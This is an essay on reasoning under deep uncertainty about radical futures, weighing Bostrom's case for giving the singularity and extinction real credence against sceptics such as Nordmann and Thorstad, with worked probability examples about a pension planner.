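# Acting under deep ignorance about radical futures: how much probability to give scenarios that sound far-fetched

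## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to discuss it

A radical future is one in which human life ends or its basic conditions change beyond recognition. Examples are human extinction and a world in which machines do all the thinking that people now do, and do it far better. Nobody knows whether or when such things will happen, and philosophers, economists and forecasters disagree about how to act in that ignorance. Some hold that people should give radical futures more than a negligible probability and plan accordingly. Others want evidence for a speculative scenario before anyone plans around it, and some doubt that a single probability can represent so little knowledge.

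A planner designing a 40-year pension scheme needs to estimate future wages, investment returns and lifespans. A colleague tells her that machines may transform the economy well before the scheme closes. She cannot check the claim, so she is tempted to ignore it and extrapolate from the last few decades.

A planner who leaves out a radical scenario is still making a forecast. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) lists climate change, nuclear waste disposal and population policy among the policy areas with long horizons, and observes that arguments about them often rely on unstated assumptions about humanity's future. The planner's unstated assumption is that the recent pace of change will hold. Even that pace would bring large changes. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, calculated in 2007 that if the world economy kept growing as it had for half a century, the world would be seven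 times richer by 2050. He also notes that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. A planner who uses today's mortality tables assumes that medicine will achieve nothing like this while the scheme runs, and she may well be right.

The planner might answer that she will adapt instead of forecasting. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz defended roughly this view in a 2001 paper on nanotechnology. They argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that each item on their list depends on prediction. Experience, for instance, helps only if the lessons of the past will still apply. He grants that flexible plans are often wise and that forecasts of technology are notoriously unreliable. His reply therefore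 shows that the planner cannot avoid predicting something, but not that she can predict radical futures well.

Her problem contains three questions that are easy to confuse: how probable the transformation is, how firm that probability is (how far a modest piece of new evidence would move it), and what it should change in the plan. Two advisers may both answer "one in ten", one after years of study and the other as a quick guess. A single persuasive article might move the casual adviser to three in ten and leave the careful one's estimate unchanged. A high probability also doesn't always matter to the choice. If every design the planner is considering would fare equally well in a transformed economy, the chance of a transformation gives her no reason to prefer one design to another.

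### Credence, prior, expected value and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in a claim finds it as likely as drawing a heart from a shuffled pack.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) gives a good example in his memoir of his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Around 1930, most junior lecturers in German universities were counting on becoming professors soon. Von Neumann calculated that the universities could expect to make three such appointments in three years, and that 40 lecturers were waiting. With nothing else to tell the candidates apart, each should have had a credence of 3/40, or 0.075, in his own success.

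A prior is the credence a person holds before taking the specific evidence on a question into account. If one person in a hundred has a disease, the prior for a randomly chosen person is 0.01. A test result that is ten times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it raises the probability to about 0.09. The statistician Irving John Good held that priors enter into every practical inference, whether people notice or not. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gives the comic example of salesmen who make a speech synthesiser's mumbling easy to understand by telling the audience beforehand what it will say.

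A person who gives a scenario a prior probability of exactly 0 can never learn that he was wrong, because updating on evidence multiplies the prior by a factor, and zero times anything is zero. According to Gizmodo, a technology news site, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose. For the same reason, the planner should not give a transformed economy a probability of 0, but this reasoning doesn't determine whether she should give it one in five or one in a billion.

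The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 0.1 chance of £1,000 and a 0.9 chance of nothing has an expected value of £100. Good applied the idea on a much larger scale. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, made "the Keynes" a unit of value, and suggested that a machine far cleverer than any person might be worth a million of them. He thought that perhaps a thousandth of a Keynes, £100 million, could be raised to build it. On those figures, the project breaks even if its chance of success is one in a billion. A probability that small matters only because the stake is enormous, whereas a probability of one in a thousand can be enough to change an ordinary plan. Good also noted that the machine's value could be positive or negative,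 since the human race might become redundant. An expected value calculation like this is of little use until someone has settled whether its largest term is a gain or a loss.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 0.7 chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. The German lecturers would have been badly calibrated if all 40 had put their chances at 0.9. Together they would have expected 36 chairs, when the universities were likely to fill three. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one miss proves little. Ulam reports that von Neumann was right about most of the political events that led to the Second World War, but wrong afterwards in thinking a new calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. An event with a true chance of 0.9 fails to happen one time in ten, so the peaceful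 outcome doesn't by itself show that he was overconfident. Forecasts of radical futures are few and take decades to resolve, so it is hard to establish how well calibrated anyone is on them.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

All four definitions assume that there are probabilities to work with. The economist Frank Knight thought that in much of economic life there are none. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he set out to explain why businesses go on making profits when, in theory, perfect competition should eliminate them. His explanation distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk is "a quantity susceptible of measurement" (quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research, AIER). Under uncertainty, several outcomes are possible and nobody can measure their probabilities.

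The pension planner faces both. She can use records of millions of deaths to work out what share of 65-year-olds will reach 85 if conditions stay as they are, and price pensions accordingly. But she has no comparable record of how often economies like ours give way to machine economies within 40 years.

One objection to drawing the line so sharply is that a credence is a degree of belief and doesn't require frequency data, so the planner can always name one, if only by asking herself at what odds she would bet. On this view, Knight's distinction is a matter of degree. The mortality figure is firm and the figure for machine economies is soft, but both are probabilities. A follower of Knight can answer that a number obtained by demanding a bet reflects the demand as much as any knowledge. This disagreement is unresolved and underlies much of the dispute over radical futures.

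Later writers on planning use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of the world or the full list of outcomes. This is broader than Knight's uncertainty, in which a planner may have no probability for a machine economy but still know what she is trying to predict. Under deep uncertainty, she may not know whether wages, savings and retirement would mean anything in such an economy, or whether anyone has thought of the outcome that matters most. Bostrom points out that people first conceived of many of the gravest known threats to humanity only in recent decades, and infers that others probably remain to be discovered.

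### The singularity hypothesis

Most of this debate has been about one radical future, the technological singularity. Bostrom uses the term "singularity hypothesis" for the idea that a period of extremely rapid technological growth will abruptly take humanity out of its present condition.

The word "singularity" goes back to Ulam's memoir. He recalls a conversation about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live, as if history were nearing "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence, following a worry of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose interest in science. It gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

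In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the full argument in his 1965 paper, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the process might start with a machine of ordinary human abilities. If engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He also judged it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

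The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous. The economist Robin Hanson, who ran an online debate on the subject, reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) that Vinge had been speaking about it since the 1980s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea, and he thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers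 believed. In that case, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress in hardware would level off before anything "woke up".

Other writers have since used the word more broadly. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings and sorts the main ones into three groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. We learn little from someone who gives "the singularity" a probability of 0.2 unless they say which meaning they intend.

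### Sudden and soon

Believers in the singularity usually hold that the change will be abrupt and will come within a few decades. Bostrom remarks that these two claims are logically distinct, and they also rest on different evidence. Vinge argued that the change would come soon because computer hardware was steadily improving, and that it would be sudden because of Good's feedback loop.

The loop alone does not guarantee an explosion. As Bostrom explains, researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further step may demand more intelligence than the last. Growth runs away only if intelligence rises faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and it must go on doing so long enough to change the human condition. A simple growth equation that Sandberg discusses makes the condition exact:

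X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g sets the overall pace, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. Growth is exponential if φ is 1 and slower than exponential if φ is below 1. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. The figures below are calculated with X starting at 1 and g at 0.02 a year.

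| | After 10 years | After 40 years | After 49 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.96 | 2.22 |
| φ = 1 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| φ = 2 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 50.0 |

With φ at 2, the curve becomes infinite in year 50. Ten years of data would hardly distinguish the three cases, especially if the measurements were noisy. If g were a tenth as large, the φ = 2 curve would keep its shape, but the blow-up, though still sudden, would not come until year 500. The model can be informative even if knowledge never becomes infinite. Sandberg treats the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies, and that some abrupt change of regime may lie near that point.

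Writers have held each claim without the other. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a claim that sets no date for the start (quoted in a timeline of early ideas in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a singularity around 2045 but, on Bostrom's reading, pictures it as progress in general steadily speeding up, with no overnight transformation.

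The planner has practical reasons to separate how soon a transformation comes from how abrupt it is. An abrupt change two centuries from now would not affect her scheme. A gradual one that begins in ten years would affect it badly but leave time to revise the contributions. She would be caught unprepared by a change that is both soon and abrupt, which is less probable than either feature alone. If she gives 0.3 to a transformation within 40 years, and 0.2 to its being abrupt if it comes in that time, her credence in an abrupt transformation during the life of the scheme is 0.06.

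### Absurd, unprecedented and improbable

People often dismiss a radical future with a single gesture that mixes three different complaints.

"It sounds absurd" describes a listener's reaction. Good conceded that his remarks about machines that people would fear, respect and perhaps love might seem fanciful to some readers, though they seemed real and urgent to him. These reactions change as ideas become familiar. Vinge thought in 1993 that radical ideas had once taken decades to reach the wider culture but now took about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

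Calling an event unprecedented describes the historical record, and many unprecedented events are close to certain. For example, a well-shuffled pack of cards is almost surely in an order that no pack has been in before. Without precedents, however, we can't use the easiest method of finding a probability, which is to count past cases. Good called estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred one of the main difficulties in the theory of information retrieval. He thought it was also relevant to intelligence in general, since people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

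Someone who calls an event improbable is assigning it a low credence and should give a reason for doing so. An improbable event need not be strange or new. For example, a particular lottery ticket winning next week is a familiar kind of event, but it is very unlikely.

The first two complaints can still be evidence for the third. A perpetual motion machine sounds absurd to an engineer because it contradicts physics she has good reason to trust, and her reaction reflects that knowledge. If something could have happened in any of the last thousand years and never did, its chance of happening next year is probably small, provided that next year resembles the others. The planner and her colleague disagree about whether the coming decades will resemble the past in the relevant way.

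## The case for giving radical futures real probability

The pension planner's colleague can't prove that a transformation is coming, but the best-known argument for his view starts from their shared uncertainty. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge (not his 2014 book of the same name), Bostrom (2009) considered how long it would take to build a machine with human-level general intelligence. It did not seem imminent to him, but he thought it might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and he doubted that anyone was yet in a position to know which. He concluded that people should acknowledge the uncertainty by "assigning some non-trivial degree of credence to each of these possibilities".

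That remark concerns only the date of human-level machines. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom argues that the human condition is unlikely to stay as it is for ever, and that a singularity is a realistic way for it to change if certain technologies prove feasible. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has knowledge that rules out a singularity, or that rules out any broad range of dates for one.
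2. A credence close to zero is reasonable only for someone who has such knowledge.
3. People should therefore give a singularity a credence well above zero.
4. They should also spread that credence over a wide range of dates, including near ones.

### How far ignorance supports the conclusion

The human brain makes the first premise easier to accept, because it is a physical system already known to be capable of general intelligence. Bostrom thinks copying the brain piece by piece is the surest way to succeed eventually, though a less brain-like design might get there sooner. Anyone who rules out human-level machines has to explain why only a brain could do what a brain does. A singularity also requires an abrupt jump beyond the human level, so it is easier to doubt, but nobody has shown that such a jump is impossible.

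The second premise links ignorance to credence. Bostrom makes a similar point about the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk that people ran, because the disaster had some probability given what they knew at the time, and people can only decide on the knowledge they have. A credence near zero became reasonable once physics had ruled the disaster out.

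As it stands, the second premise is too strong. Nothing I know rules out a particular lottery ticket winning, yet I should give it a probability near zero because I know roughly how many other tickets there are. Likewise, the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures can't add up to more than 1, so at most a thousand of them can each have a probability of one in a thousand. A novelist could easily invent five thousand such futures that nobody could rule out.

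The argument therefore works best for broad claims. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, declined to tell detailed stories about the future because a story with many steps is improbable as a whole, even if each step is probable. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each, given the steps before, have a joint probability of about 0.11. "Machines will surpass people at most intellectual work" can come true in far more ways than a story that names the company, the year and the method. But accepting only the broad claim tells a planner little about what to prepare for. A pension planner may give a transformed economy a one in ten chance and still not know whether it would make her pensioners rich or make money worthless.

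### Prediction as a matter of degree

Too much ignorance would undermine the argument. If people knew nothing about the long-term future, a credence of one in ten would be no better justified than a credence of one in a billion. Bostrom needs a middle position, in which people know too little to dismiss radical futures but enough to prefer some credences to others. He describes it in his reply to Crow and Sarewitz, the writers on nanotechnology who thought that preparing for the future does not require accurate prediction.

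Bostrom answers that predictability comes in degrees and doesn't always fall as we look further ahead. We may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, yet be confident that she will have arrived after five. Someone who can't pick out the one future that will happen still has some predictive knowledge if they can rule out a single scenario, or have grounds for calling one set of probabilities less reasonable than another. Bostrom thinks we are somewhere between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue.

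Bostrom had made a similar argument in Hanson's online debate of 1998. Vinge had described the singularity as an opaque wall across the future. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it stopped them thinking. He pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought some things were predictable even after a singularity. For example, we should be able to predict something about what a superintelligence will do from the values of the people who build it, unless they make a serious mistake.

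In his reply, he also points out that plans to adapt as events unfold have a weakness, because there may be traps that people can avoid only if they see them in advance. An abrupt transformation would be such a trap for the pension planner.

Bostrom argues that the less radical alternatives cannot last. He gives no probability for a singularity in the paper, and the reply leaves open how much weight a radical future should have.

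### Why a permanent plateau is unlikely

Bostrom sorts the long-term possibilities into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. By posthumanity he means a level of technology or wealth at which the human condition has changed radically, for instance in population size, lifespan or people's control over what they experience. If the four families cover everything that could happen, their probabilities add up to 1, and any reason to doubt collapse and plateau is a reason to expect one of the two radical futures, extinction or posthumanity. This grouping also addresses the problem of the novelist's five thousand futures, since four families can easily all have substantial probabilities.

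Recurrent collapse is the idea that civilisation falls, recovers and falls again without end. For this to happen, every collapse must be bad enough to destroy civilisation but not bad enough to destroy the species, and no recovery can lead civilisation to permanently escape the cycle. If each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of ending in either extinction or a lasting escape, the chance that the pattern survives 50 cycles is about 0.5 per cent. Bostrom concludes that the pattern will eventually break with probability one, unless the chance of breaking it shrinks towards zero fast enough.

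A plateau could begin now or later. In a shorter version of the paper with the same title, Bostrom suggests that many people tacitly assume it has already begun. They expect politics, culture and gadgets to change, but not the basic conditions of life. He finds this implausible, since it would mean that we reached our final condition just when change was faster than ever. In the longer paper, he compresses the history of the Earth into a single year. On that scale, agriculture began little more than a minute ago and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds ago. He adds that if growth continued at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer in 2100.

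These comparisons show that the present is unusual, but its rapid growth might be temporary. Bostrom notes that a long rise can be one phase of a cycle, so he also considers a plateau at a higher level and asks what could keep humanity there permanently.

Bostrom argues that the laws of physics appear to permit posthuman ways of living, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technology needed for them.

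Difficulty could also prevent a posthuman condition, though a long series of hard but feasible steps would only delay it. A route would be permanently blocked only if it depended on systems so complex and intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or from parts that engineers can test separately. Bostrom grants that complexity can defeat people. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that safety devices often backfire because they add complications, and Bostrom gives the example of extra security guards, any of whom might be working for the attackers. But a permanent plateau requires barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route. If there were three routes, each with an independent 0.7 chance of being a dead end, the chance that all three failed would be 0.34. If all three depended on the same human limit, such as how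 much complexity an organisation can manage, that chance could be as high as 0.7.

Humanity might also decide to stop developing new technology. The decision would have to cover every country and every underground laboratory, and hold for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that enforcing it through mind control or total surveillance might change the human condition enough to count as posthuman. Yet he also thinks a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers might choose to preserve things as they are. Whether that counts as a plateau or a radical future depends on where one draws the line, but a planner living under such a government would hardly consider it business as usual.

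These replies rely on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that as long as research and development don't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom presents this only as a conjecture. It would be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if nobody ever got round to developing it.

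In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the "argument from absence of counterarguments" grows weaker the further ahead we look. He asks whether anyone before 1950 wrote a forecast of the twenty-first century that doesn't now seem mostly quaint. He says that, partly for this reason, he has never taken the building of quantum computers for granted either. Bostrom's case against the plateau is largely an argument from absence of counterarguments, since he lists the obstacles he can think of and finds each one inadequate.

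He has a partial defence. Engineers can use established physics and computer simulation to study machines that nobody can yet build, a method that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science. A calculation that a machine is possible does not become dated the way a prediction about daily life does. But it shows only that people could build the machine, and a forecaster has to claim that they will. I think Aaronson's objection weakens the case against a permanent plateau but does not defeat it. There is still good reason to expect some radical change in the very long run, though with less confidence than a list of obstacles already overcome suggests.

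### From "eventually" to "within 50 years"

None of this helps the pension planner yet, because Bostrom says he is not much concerned with timescales in his argument against a plateau.

He usefully asks doubters whether they doubt that these technologies are feasible or only that they will come soon. He also asks whether the difficulty of developing something is a reason to think it will never exist, even in 200 or 10,000 years. A doubter who answers "not even in 10,000 years" is making a very confident claim about what people will be unable to do. Most doubters would probably answer that they meant the next few decades, which concedes that the change may come and leaves only the timing in dispute.

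This disagreement can be very large in practice. Suppose, to isolate the question of timing, that a radical change is certain to come within 10,000 years. If every year is equally likely, the chance that it comes in the next 50 is 0.5 per cent.

Now suppose instead that the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 years. Each tenfold stretch of time then gets the same share: a third for 10 to 100 years from now, a third for 100 to 1,000, and a third for 1,000 to 10,000. The chance of a change within 50 years is

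ln(50/10) / ln(10,000/10) ≈ 0.23

or about 23 per cent, which is 46 times as high. The table shows what happens when the range of dates changes as well.

| How the probability is spread | Range of dates | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over years | 0 to 1,000 years from now | 5% |
| Evenly over years | 0 to 10,000 years from now | 0.5% |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale | 10 to 1,000 years from now | 35% |
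| Evenly on a logarithmic scale | 10 to 10,000 years from now | 23% |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale | 10 to 100,000 years from now | 17% |
| Evenly on a logarithmic scale | 40 to 10,000 years from now | 4% |

On the logarithmic scale, the earliest possible date affects the probability much more than the latest, which makes only a moderate difference. Moving the earliest date from 10 years to 40 cuts the probability from 23 per cent to 4. Someone who knows only that the change will come eventually has no obvious reason to prefer any of these rows.

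Even 0.5 per cent, or one in 200, is enough to affect an ordinary plan, so the choice matters mainly for how much the planner should do. Her scheme runs for 40 years, and the two spreads over 10,000 years put the probability of a transformed economy in that time at 0.4 per cent and 20 per cent. Suppose she can spend £1 million now on a precaution that will save the scheme £100 million if the economy is transformed. The precaution is worth £400,000 at 0.4 per cent, which is less than it costs, but £20 million at 20 per cent, so she should buy it only if she accepts the higher figure.

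Bostrom's wording favours the logarithmic spread. His Edge essay listed three possible periods, each longer than the last: a couple of decades, many decades, and centuries. Giving each a fair share puts a good deal of probability on the near future. If he had listed the next hundred centuries one by one and applied the same rule, this century would have received about 1 per cent. The logarithmic spread also implies that a change in a particular year 20 years from now is a hundred times as likely as a change in a particular year 2,000 years from now. That may well be right, given how fast technology is changing and how many people are working on it, but then the number is based on evidence about the present rather than on ignorance.

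### What Bostrom has used as evidence about timing

*How long before superintelligence?* (Bostrom 2006, first published in 1998) outlines a case for superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of this century. Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the likely growth of computer hardware, and considered how researchers might produce the software by imitating the brain. He thought the probability of this happening by 2033 was below 50 per cent, but that people should take the possibility seriously. His claim is more informative than the one in the Edge essay and easier to criticise, since a reader can check the hardware trend and ask whether the software will follow.

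Economic history is a weaker guide. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom noted that the world economy began to double much faster after the arrival of agriculture and again after the Industrial Revolution. Another such shift this century, he wrote, could make the economy several orders of magnitude larger by 2100. He describes the same pattern in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his 2014 book, but remarks that "we do not place much weight on this observation". Two or three shifts are a small sample from which to predict another.

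Bostrom is also unconvinced by Kurzweil, who extrapolated fast-growing technologies to reach his date of 2045. Bostrom objects that the trends may not continue for four decades, and that computing and biotechnology are a hand-picked sample. Economic growth reflects every technology in proportion to its economic importance, and the world economy doubles only about every 20 years. Over 40 years, a technology that doubles every two years improves about a millionfold, while an economy that doubles every 20 years grows fourfold. Bostrom also doubts that progress has sped up as steadily as Kurzweil believes, and cites Vaclav Smil, a historian of technology who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history.

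In 2009 the birth of superintelligence did not seem imminent to Bostrom, but on his website he now describes it as "presumably not very far off". The argument from ignorance allows for this change, because it supplies a starting credence that later evidence can raise or lower.

### From human-level machines to an explosion

A singularity in Bostrom's sense is an abrupt change, so human-level machines alone would not be one. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the singularity hypothesis at length in 2010. Arguments for it, like Good's, commonly proceed in three steps, from human-level machines to more intelligent ones and then to machines far beyond any human. A person can accept the early steps and reject the last. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the one before, the probability of all three is about 0.51.

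In the Edge essay, Bostrom argues that the later links should follow quickly however long the first one takes. An artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one, and a copied machine starts with everything its predecessors learned, whereas a child has to be taught. In the fastest version he describes, Good's feedback loop produces radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. He also allows for a slower transition, and thinks the transition would be hugely important at either speed.

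Bostrom admits that the process could still stall if further improvements get harder faster than intelligence grows. To get around this problem, he turns to uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Technicians would scan a preserved brain slice by slice, use software to reconstruct its network of neurons from the images, and run a model of the network on a computer. He suggests that with very good scanners and enough computing power, they could do this without understanding much more about the brain than neuroscientists did when he wrote.

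Bostrom concludes that if uploading a human mind is feasible, a singularity is realistic just from the number of copies, without anyone having to design a cleverer mind. If a copy takes an hour to make and every copy can itself be copied, one uploaded engineer becomes more than a million in 20 hours, provided that the computers to run them already exist.

I find this the most persuasive part of his case for an abrupt change, though three things could slow the change down. A million copies of one engineer would need a million computers, and building the factories to produce those takes longer than making the copies. The copies would also start with the same training and blind spots, so they might be much better at carrying out a large project than at having a new idea. And some of their experiments would take as long as anyone else's.

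Uploading also shows why it matters whether developments are alternative routes to a radical future or steps in the same route. Each added step lowers the probability of the outcome, while each added route raises it. Sceptics tend to think about the number of steps in each route, and believers about the number of routes. If uploading and conventional artificial intelligence each had an independent 0.3 chance of leading to an intelligence explosion, the chance that at least one did so would be 0.51.

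### Estimates of extinction and who publishes them

Some writers have put numbers on the risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the probability that humanity will not survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century. The legal scholar Richard Posner called the risk "significant" but gave no figure. Bostrom himself had written that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He defines an existential disaster as one that either wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential, so the term covers more than extinction.

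If the risk is the same every year, Leslie's estimate gives about 3 per cent over the planner's 40-year horizon, and Rees's gives about 24 per cent. Bostrom's 25 per cent is harder to convert because the two versions of *The Future of Humanity* describe it differently. The shorter version describes it as the probability of disaster in this century, which gives about 11 per cent over 40 years. The longer version attaches no time limit, so its 25 per cent is the probability of disaster eventually and gives no figure for any particular period.

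Bostrom warns that the numbers may be so alarming because of publication bias, since scholars who think the threat is severe are more likely to write books about it. He still finds it noteworthy that everyone who has looked into the matter seriously seems to agree that the risk is serious. But publication bias would produce the same agreement. If 200 scholars thought about human extinction and only the five most worried wrote books, those five would agree, and readers would not see the views of the other 195.

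A reader can partly avoid the problem by judging the reasons instead of counting the authors. Bostrom's main reason is that humanity has survived natural hazards for a long time, whereas nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and superintelligent machines are new. The claim about natural hazards is easy to check. If they had carried even a one in 20,000 chance of extinction each year, humanity would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years. This record may still make the risk look lower than it is, because no one would be here to observe it if humanity had died out. Bostrom, with Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg, has called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it can lead people to underestimate some kinds of catastrophe. The new hazards have hardly any record, so estimates of them depend almost entirely on arguments about how the technology might work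 and what people would do with it.

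## The case that speculative futures must earn attention first

Planners must decide how good the arguments for a radical future have to be before they spend time or money on it. Bostrom thinks such a future deserves some credence if nobody can rule it out, but sceptics set a higher bar. Some object to spending resources on futures that may never come. Others think the arguments for an intelligence explosion are too weak.

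### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised debates about human enhancement, such as whether people will have a right to technologies that make them immortal. He noticed that writers often begin by saying that if some technology were possible, it would raise a serious problem. By the end of the sentence, they have dropped the "if" and are telling readers that they must deal with the problem now.

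His sharpest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever abolish ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But that doesn't justify accusing people who doubt the research today of being complicit in murder, because they may be right that it will fail.

Extrapolation is one way of losing the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and according to the minutes, similar progress might bring it up to natural speech by 2020. But almost any kind of curve can be fitted to two data points. A straight line gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, and an exponential curve gives about 1.4 million. Nordmann also doubted that the trend led towards speech at all, because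 operating a device by concentrating is different from transmitting a thought.

He thinks such arguments do harm because ethical concern is scarce. For instance, he thinks visions of mind-reading machines draw attention away from deep brain stimulation, which already changes patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch. He contrasts these visions with global warming, where politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and the forecast assumed no scientific breakthrough.

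Nordmann accuses Bostrom of reversing this burden of proof. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level machines is making a big assumption that could well turn out false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as a step from "we can't be certain" to "both are equally likely". He compares it to creationists' demand for equal treatment on the grounds that biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution. The charge is only partly fair, because Bostrom asked readers to consider a possibility, and a credence of one in ten would justify that just as well as one in two. But he gives no evidence for either figure in the passage.

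A rule against speculation would have serious drawbacks of its own. People can most easily change the course of a technology before anyone has built it, when every claim about its effects is still speculative. If ethicists had to wait until a technology was likely to arrive, they would have nothing to say to the people deciding whether to fund it. Likelihood is also only part of what matters. Homeowners sensibly insure against fire even though most houses never burn down. A planner who is short of time should spend it where thought would do the most good, which may be on a scenario that will probably never happen.

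This refutes the case for banning improbable scenarios, but it doesn't answer Nordmann's complaint about the missing "if". The planner needs some idea of how probable a scenario is to work out what an hour of thought about it is worth, and a writer who moves from "if" to "then" leaves that probability out.

Nordmann suggests that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by looking at the present, for instance by checking whether a scenario underlies research that is already funded. Self-improving AI now passes that test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's AI systems took on more and more of the work of building their successors, though it treats systems that can do all of that work as a future development. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) rejects the step from automated AI research to general superintelligence, but he calls it almost the default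 story of AI progress and the strategy of those pursuing it. A scenario that passes Nordmann's test deserves scrutiny, but it may still be improbable.

### Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve themselves until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

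That takes extraordinary growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Doubling every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most believers therefore assume that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

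Thorstad begins by arguing that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior, require extraordinary evidence. Believers in explosive growth do not meet this burden by showing that it is physically possible or that nobody has ruled it out. They must also show that it would last. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model extrapolated it to infinity in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

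The population example is a good warning against extrapolating an accelerating curve, but it also shows that growth can stop and still leave a changed world. Thorstad calls the final effect on population relatively modest, but 11 billion is almost seven times the 1.6 billion of 1900. The burden-of-proof argument also depends on a low prior that it cannot justify. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.1 will not find the claim extraordinary, and Thorstad needs further reasons to persuade her that she should have started lower.

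**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. Bostrom had said much the same about easy improvements, but Thorstad adds figures:

- American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent.
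- Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity fell 18-fold, because the industry put in correspondingly more effort.

He expects machines to meet the same difficulty, because it belongs to the problem and not to the researcher.

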